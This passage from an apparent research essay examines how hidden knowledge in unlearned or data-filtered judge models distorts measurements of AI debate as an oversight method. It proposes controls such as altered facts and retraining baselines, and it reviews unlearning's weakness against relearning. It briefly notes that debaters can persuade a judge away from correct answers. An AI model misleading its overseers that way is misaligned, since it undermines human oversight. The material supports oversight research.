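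The errors can cancel in the debate score and still distort a comparison with consultancy. An ignorant judge scores about 50% in consultancy, and poor reading cannot lower that score much because the judge is already guessing. If consultancy also reactivates knowledge on 15% of the questions, the judge will score 56.8%. The measured advantage of debate is then 3.4 points, although its true advantage is 10.

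Stronger unlearning may replace one error with the other. The next table uses made-up values for three judges that unlearned the same subject with increasing strength. All three score at chance when tested closed-book, and the true uplift is 10 points for each.

| Strength of unlearning | Questions with reactivated knowledge | Accuracy on the rest | Measured accuracy | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
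| Light | 30% | 58% | 69.1% | 19.1 points |
| Medium | 15% | 54% | 60.2% | 10.2 points |
| Strong | 5% | 51% | 53.2% | 3.2 points |

An experimenter who saw only the last column might conclude that debate works very well, moderately or hardly at all, depending on a training setting that has nothing to do with debate. The medium judge happens to give the right answer, but the experimenter couldn't tell that from these scores.

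In experiments, stronger unlearning has also damaged skills and knowledge the model was meant to keep. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports a series of RMU runs on arithmetic with increasingly large training steps. Accuracy on the skills to be forgotten fell from 86.8% to 22.8%, then 2.5%, then zero, while accuracy on the skills to be kept fell from 87.5% to 75.8%, 44.3% and 14%. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that the loss for entities not targeted for removal grew from 0.066 after one pass through the training data to 0.855 after eight, closely following the loss for the targeted entities.

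Stronger training does not guarantee that less knowledge remains, either. Deeb and Roger still recovered many dates from a model that RMU had reduced to guessing on the retain set. As a judge, such a model would have knowledge left in its weights and little ability to follow a debate.

The likely direction of the error also depends on the unlearning method. In Pan and Wang's tests, asking an RMU model to reconsider its answers recovered almost none of the forgotten knowledge, but text on the forgotten subject badly disrupted its other answers. A debate experiment with that kind of judge would therefore be more likely to underestimate the value of debate than to exaggerate it. NPO does less harm to the judge's reading ability but allows more knowledge to return in some models, so an experiment using it could either underestimate or exaggerate the value of debate.

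## Controls and comparison judges

Extra tests on the same judge can help distinguish what the debaters taught it from what it remembered. A judge that never learned the subject avoids most of the problem, but such judges cost more to make, and existing ones are weak models.

### Five controls

The table lists five controls and the expected results for two kinds of judge, both of which guess in the closed-book test. The controls marked as proposals do not come from any published debate experiment, but each is based on an existing test of another kind.

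| Control | Ignorant judge | Judge with hidden knowledge | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the false side's speeches | Accepts them as often as it accepts speeches on an invented subject | Accepts them less often | Proposal |
| On-topic text that lacks the answer | Stays at 50% | Rises above 50% | Proposal |
| Debates about altered facts | Is as accurate as on the real facts | Is less accurate than on the real facts | Proposal |
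| Several strengths of unlearning | Has the same accuracy at every strength | Loses accuracy as strength increases | Proposal |
| Facts supplied in the prompt | Uses true and altered facts equally well | Uses true facts more readily | Existing test; the altered version is a proposal |

The figures below continue the earlier example. The judge has hidden knowledge of the answers to 60% of the questions, and the transcript reactivates half of that knowledge. The judge gets 95% of those questions right, and the debate would bring an ignorant judge to 60% accuracy.

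If a transcript contains only the false side, an ignorant judge has little reason to doubt it. Judges differ in how readily they accept a lone speaker, so the experimenter must first measure this on an invented subject. An ignorant judge that accepts 80% of one-sided speeches on that subject should score 20% on transcripts with only the false side. The judge in the example would score 24.5% if the speeches reactivated a tenth of its hidden knowledge, and 42.5% if they reactivated half. It would take several hundred questions to tell 24.5% from 20%.

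The smaller figure may be more realistic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many errors in consultancies between people to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. A speaker who avoids mentioning Concorde also withholds the word that might have reactivated the judge's memory. A low score on this control is therefore only weak evidence of ignorance, though a high score is good evidence of hidden knowledge. The speeches should come from the opening round of a debate in which both sides write at the same time, because later speeches repeat some of the opponent's facts.

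The simplest source of on-topic text that lacks the answer is a debate about a different question. For example, the judge could read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight and then say whether Concorde first flew in 1968 or 1969. Carro and colleagues did something similar to test whether what judges learned from one debate carried over to a related question. Their human judges' accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, which was not significant. Their paired questions shared a general belief, so a reader could partly reason from one to the other, whereas this control needs facts that do not imply one another.

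With such facts, an ignorant judge stays at 50% and the judge in the example scores 63.5%. On 200 questions, a guessing judge scores within 7 points of 50% about 95% of the time, so the difference would be easy to see. A score near 50% is harder to interpret for a model unlearned with RMU, because the text may have disrupted its answers rather than failed to reactivate any knowledge.

Altered facts give the most informative control of the five. The experimenter rewrites the debaters' source material so that, for example, the WHO's founding year is 1949, and marks the judge by the altered version. An ignorant judge cannot tell the difference and scores 60% either way. The judge in the example scores 70.5% on the real facts but only

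0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.435

on the altered ones, because its memory now leads it to the wrong answer. Lee and colleagues used the same idea when they gave judges wrong reference answers.

These two scores also allow a correction. Let M be their average and G the gap between them. If the judge is always right about what it remembers, an ignorant judge's accuracy would be

d = (M − G/2) / (1 − G)

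Here M is 0.57 and G is 0.27, which gives an estimate of 59.6%, close to the true 60%. The judge in the example is right about only 95% of what it remembers, but the formula is not very sensitive to this. At 80%, the estimate would be 58.5%.

The correction assumes that debates about altered facts are as persuasive as debates about real facts and reactivate as much knowledge. Debaters with knowledge that the WHO dates from 1948 may argue less convincingly for 1949, and a judge may detect a conflict with its remaining knowledge. Isolated dates are safer to alter than facts with many consequences.

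The fourth control compares several judges made from one base model and unlearned at different strengths. Deeb and Roger made a similar series by varying the weight of RMU's retain term from 0 to 1,000, and then retrained each version. If unlearning had removed the knowledge at every strength, the judges would do equally well after a debate, provided they could all still read. A fall in accuracy could come from weaker reactivation or from damage to reading. The on-topic control can distinguish these causes, as it does for the three imaginary judges in the previous section.

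| Strength of unlearning | On-topic text without the answer | After a debate | Accuracy on questions not answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 63.5% | 69.1% | 58% |
| Medium | 56.8% | 60.2% | 54% |
| Strong | 52.3% | 53.2% | 51% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that on-topic text reactivates as much knowledge as a debate and that 95% of what the judge remembers is correct. The corrected uplifts are 8, 4 and 1 points, against a true value of 10. The lightly unlearned judge comes closest, even though it has the most hidden knowledge, because unlearning damaged its reading ability the least. An experimenter who can measure reactivation may therefore do better with gentle unlearning than with the strongest unlearning available.

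The fifth control checks reading directly, with the supplied-answer test that Peng and colleagues used. A proposed extension also supplies the altered fact. A judge that reads well but doesn't know the answer will repeat whichever year it is given, the true 1948 or the altered 1949, while a damaged judge fails at both. A judge that accepts 1948 more readily than 1949 has some knowledge of the answer. A harder version could require a short inference, such as working out the year from a statement that the WHO is three years younger than the United Nations.

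### A second baseline from retraining

Retraining on independent facts can supply a second closed-book score. The experimenter copies the unlearned judge, retrains the copy on facts that the debates do not cover and that do not imply the answers, and gives it the closed-book test on the debate questions. The copy's score estimates how well the original judge would have done if its hidden knowledge had been visible from the start.

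Suppose the copy scores 0.77. In the example, this is the score if retraining restores everything, since 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77. The accuracy after a debate is 0.705, which gives two figures for the uplift:

above the suppressed baseline: 0.705 − 0.50 = 0.205

above the restored baseline: 0.705 − 0.77 = −0.065

The uplift is therefore between −6.5 and 20.5 points, a range that includes the true value of 10. The lower figure is negative because the retraining restored more answers than the debate reactivated and taught combined, not because the debate misled the judge.

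An experimenter can learn little about the value of debate from a range 27 points wide. But the width is the difference between the two closed-book scores, so the experimenter knows it before running any debates. If the retrained copy had scored 0.53, the range would have been only 3 points wide. The second baseline is therefore most useful for choosing between candidate judges.

The measured uplift is an upper bound on the true uplift if the judge's memory is more reliable than what it would conclude from the debate alone, and if it reads as well as an ignorant judge would. If unlearning has damaged the judge's reading, the measured uplift can fall below the true value. The strongly unlearned judge in the table, for example, has a measured uplift of 3.2 points when the true value is 10. The experimenter therefore needs to run the supplied-facts test before treating the measured uplift as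 an upper bound.

The lower bound holds if the debate does not push an ignorant judge below chance and if retraining restores at least as much knowledge as the debate does. Feng and colleagues hold that fine-tuning is an upper limit on other recovery methods, which would satisfy the second condition. But the tests they cite, by Che and colleagues, found this only as a tendency, and retraining can fail to restore facts that unlearning has hidden separately. The example leaves some room for error, since the lower bound stays valid as long as the copy scores at least 60.5%.

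The objection that retraining can teach the model new information matters less here than elsewhere. If the copy learns something new, the restored baseline is too high and the lower bound too low, so the range widens but still contains the true value. Deeb and Roger's untaught model scored 31.2% on four-option questions. Even if that score reflected real knowledge of a few answers, it would correspond to only about 54% on two-option questions. For an ignorant judge that scored 60% after debates, the range would then be 6 to 10 points.

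Sampling error adds to all of this. Deeb and Roger tested on 157 questions at a time, and a score on that many two-option questions has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. With 1,000 questions the margin is about 3 points, but it is hard to find 1,000 facts on one subject that do not imply one another.

The retrained copy could also judge the debates. In the example it would score 81%, 4 points above its closed-book score. All of that gain comes from the 40% of questions whose answers it does not know, so the true uplift on those questions is 4/0.4, or 10 points. This calculation is also a proposal. It works only if the debaters cannot persuade the copy to abandon answers it knows, and Claude Sonnet 4's losses after reading debates suggest that this sometimes happens.

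### Models that never read about the subject

Developers can also leave a subject out of a model's original training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary web text and others on a filtered version of the same text. They wanted to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models whose weights anyone can download. They did not test the models as judges.

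The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong version discards every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the main training text. The weak version does the same for the main text, but in the final stage of training it passes flagged documents to a small classifier, which keeps those it classifies as harmless. The table shows accuracy on two versions of the WMDP biology test, where guessing gives 25%, and on MMLU.

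| Training text | Multiple choice | Each answer rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models scored close to chance when they rated each answer without seeing the others, but well above chance on multiple choice. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Some clues in the options probably remain, since picking the longest option scores 46% on the full test. Practice on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by about 2 points each, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between them. A debate judge also chooses between options, so even a filtered judge needs a closed-book test and carefully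 matched answers.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on papers about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles the activations for unwanted text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text tests better for hidden knowledge because it should teach little of the subject. It soon undid the circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

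The result most relevant to debate comes from 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered and unfiltered models did well, but models with circuit breaking did badly. O'Brien and colleagues consider the filtered models' ability to use supplied information a weakness of filtering, since a user could supply the dangerous facts. An experimenter wants this ability in a judge, because the judge starts without the knowledge and can still learn from what it reads.

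#### What resistance to fine-tuning shows

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the fine-tuning result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. A language model computes how much attention to give each earlier word by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If someone multiplies the weights that produce the queries by 8 and divides those that produce the keys by 8, the products stay the same, and so does every output. But further training changes the model at a different rate.

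After this rescaling, the strongly filtered model reached 69.3% on its training questions in 293 steps, compared with 58.5% without rescaling and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it slower to learn than the filtered one. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model scored 60.0%. Some difference may therefore remain, though the scores varied by several points between runs.

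How fast a model relearns a subject is therefore a poor measure of how much it knew. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on filtering for security, but a much smaller one for debate, because debaters cannot fine-tune the judge. It is also a reason to try many settings when retraining a copy for the second baseline, since a copy that learns slowly could be mistaken for one that lacks the knowledge. Rosati and colleagues also prove that complete filtering leaves zero mutual information between the weights and the excluded data. This comes close to Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, and it has not been shown for unlearning methods. However, real filters miss some documents, and the remaining text may imply some of the excluded facts.

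In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen the filtering of medical text by adding gradient ascent steps on some of the excluded documents throughout the original training. A filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed to train on 0.10 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one, while the model with the added steps needed 2.09 million. Plain filtering is still better for a judge, because gradient ascent can make the final weights depend on the right answers again.

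#### Cost, judging ability and resemblance to a layperson

Each training run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,600 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, or five days on 128 of them. A contract worth $476,000 covered all the runs. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing. The computing needed grows with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a model ten times larger would need about ten times as much to train on the same text. Unlearning needs only a little further training on a model that someone else has already trained. The filtered models are free to download, but they lack knowledge of only one subject, which is poorly suited to open debates.

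The filtered models would also be weak judges. They score about 44% on MMLU and have not been separately trained to follow instructions, and O'Brien and colleagues say the models are not competitive with other open models of their size. The small models that Carro and colleagues tested were more capable, but they still tended to favour whichever argument came first. An unlearned model can start from a far stronger base model, even if unlearning removes some of its ability.

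Filtering can also remove medical knowledge that a layperson has. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training text instead of whole documents. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss outside medicine and biology. But their answers to common health questions were three to four times less coherent and relevant than an unfiltered model's, and were correct at most a tenth as often. One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria".

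Most people know that a cyst is not a bacterium, and a judge without such everyday knowledge would struggle to follow two doctors arguing. The filtered models were also worse at distinguishing neurology text from infectious disease text. Filtering whole documents harmed the answers less, probably because ordinary articles still mention illnesses in passing. Most laypeople learn what they know about medicine this way too, so this cruder filter may produce the more realistic judge.

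Even a perfectly filtered model would differ from a person in other ways. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* lists as a limitation that its judge and debaters have similar designs and training data, whereas a human overseer might make quite different mistakes. It adds that earlier models may supervise later ones, which would make the similarity realistic. Experimenters could check how closely a model judge resembles a layperson by giving both the same transcripts and comparing which arguments mislead them.

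### Distilling an unlearned model into a new network

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* uses an unlearned model as the teacher and starts the student with random weights, so knowledge can reach the student only through the teacher's predictions. Any knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but never shows up in those predictions should not transfer.

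The paper first shows why matching an ignorant model's outputs is not enough to remove knowledge. The researchers trained a small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their predictions were almost identical. When both models were trained on Korean text, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

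Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

where θ_unlearned is the unlearned model's weights and N is a set of random weights. The number α sets how much of the old network to replace, and β sets the size of the random part. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network is completely new. Distillation then continues until the model is back to at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material, or until it has gone through the training text once. More damage made the forgotten skills slower to return but took longer to repair.

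At its strongest, this method resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. These results come from small models, and the evidence from a larger one, Gemma 2 2B, is weaker. The researchers used α = 0.25 and repaired the model with 0.015% as much text as its original training data. It relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and other methods achieved a similar tradeoff. The researchers suspect the repair was too short.

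The evidence for robustness is again the speed of relearning, so the objection by Rosati and colleagues applies here too, though it is weaker when the comparison is with a model of the same design that never learned the skill. The experiments removed skills (Korean and multiplication), but a debate judge has to lack facts, and nobody has shown that such students would pass the test with independent facts.

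Distillation also passes on any fault that shows in the teacher's predictions, including knowledge that paraphrased questions can still draw out, reversed answers and gibberish. Before distillation, the teacher therefore needs to score near chance without systematically reversing answers, and to pass the supplied-facts test. A student made from such a teacher would be a stronger candidate for judge than the unlearned model, and making it would take more compute than unlearning but less than full retraining. The student would resemble a layperson about as much as its teacher does.

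### Questions the judge could not have learned

An experimenter can also skip unlearning and choose questions that the model's training could not have answered. The easiest way to do this is to invent a world. The debaters receive a description of an imaginary country with its own history and laws, and the judge sees only their arguments. Because the judge needs no retraining, it can be the strongest model available, with its reading ability intact.

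A judge may still guess the answers if the true ones are more detailed or sensible than the false ones. Experimenters can prevent this by writing two equally plausible answers first, then tossing a coin to decide which one the description will make true. The judge's closed-book accuracy should then be 50%, whatever it knows about real countries.

Documents about an imaginary country have the same drawback as hidden stories. The judge hasn't seen the document but already has the concepts needed to understand it, since trade and taxation work much the same way there as in a real country. Unlearning is at least meant to make the judge ignorant in the way a layperson is, though it may not succeed.

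Questions about events after the judge's training cutoff are closer to real oversight, because the subject and its background are real. The debaters can be newer models or can read recent documents. The events themselves must be recent, not just the questions. When O'Brien and colleagues looked for guessable questions in WMDP, they included a model whose training data reportedly ended in December 2023, three months before the benchmark came out. That model could not have memorised the benchmark, but it could have known the older science behind it. A judge can also forecast some events, so the closed-book test is still necessary.

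Questions about developments after the judge's training cutoff take little work to prepare, but the supply is limited because each new judge has a later cutoff and one subject may yield only a few dozen good questions a year. The judge is also more like a specialist who has missed some months of news than a layperson, so a protocol that helps it might not help someone who has never studied the field.

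Late questions can also serve as a control for unlearning. An experimenter could unlearn aviation from a model and then hold debates about aviation events after the model's training cutoff. Neither the original model nor the unlearned one can remember the answers, so any difference between them should come from damage to the model's ability to read debates. If the original model is right 60% of the time and the unlearned one 54%, unlearning has lowered the judge's accuracy by six points.
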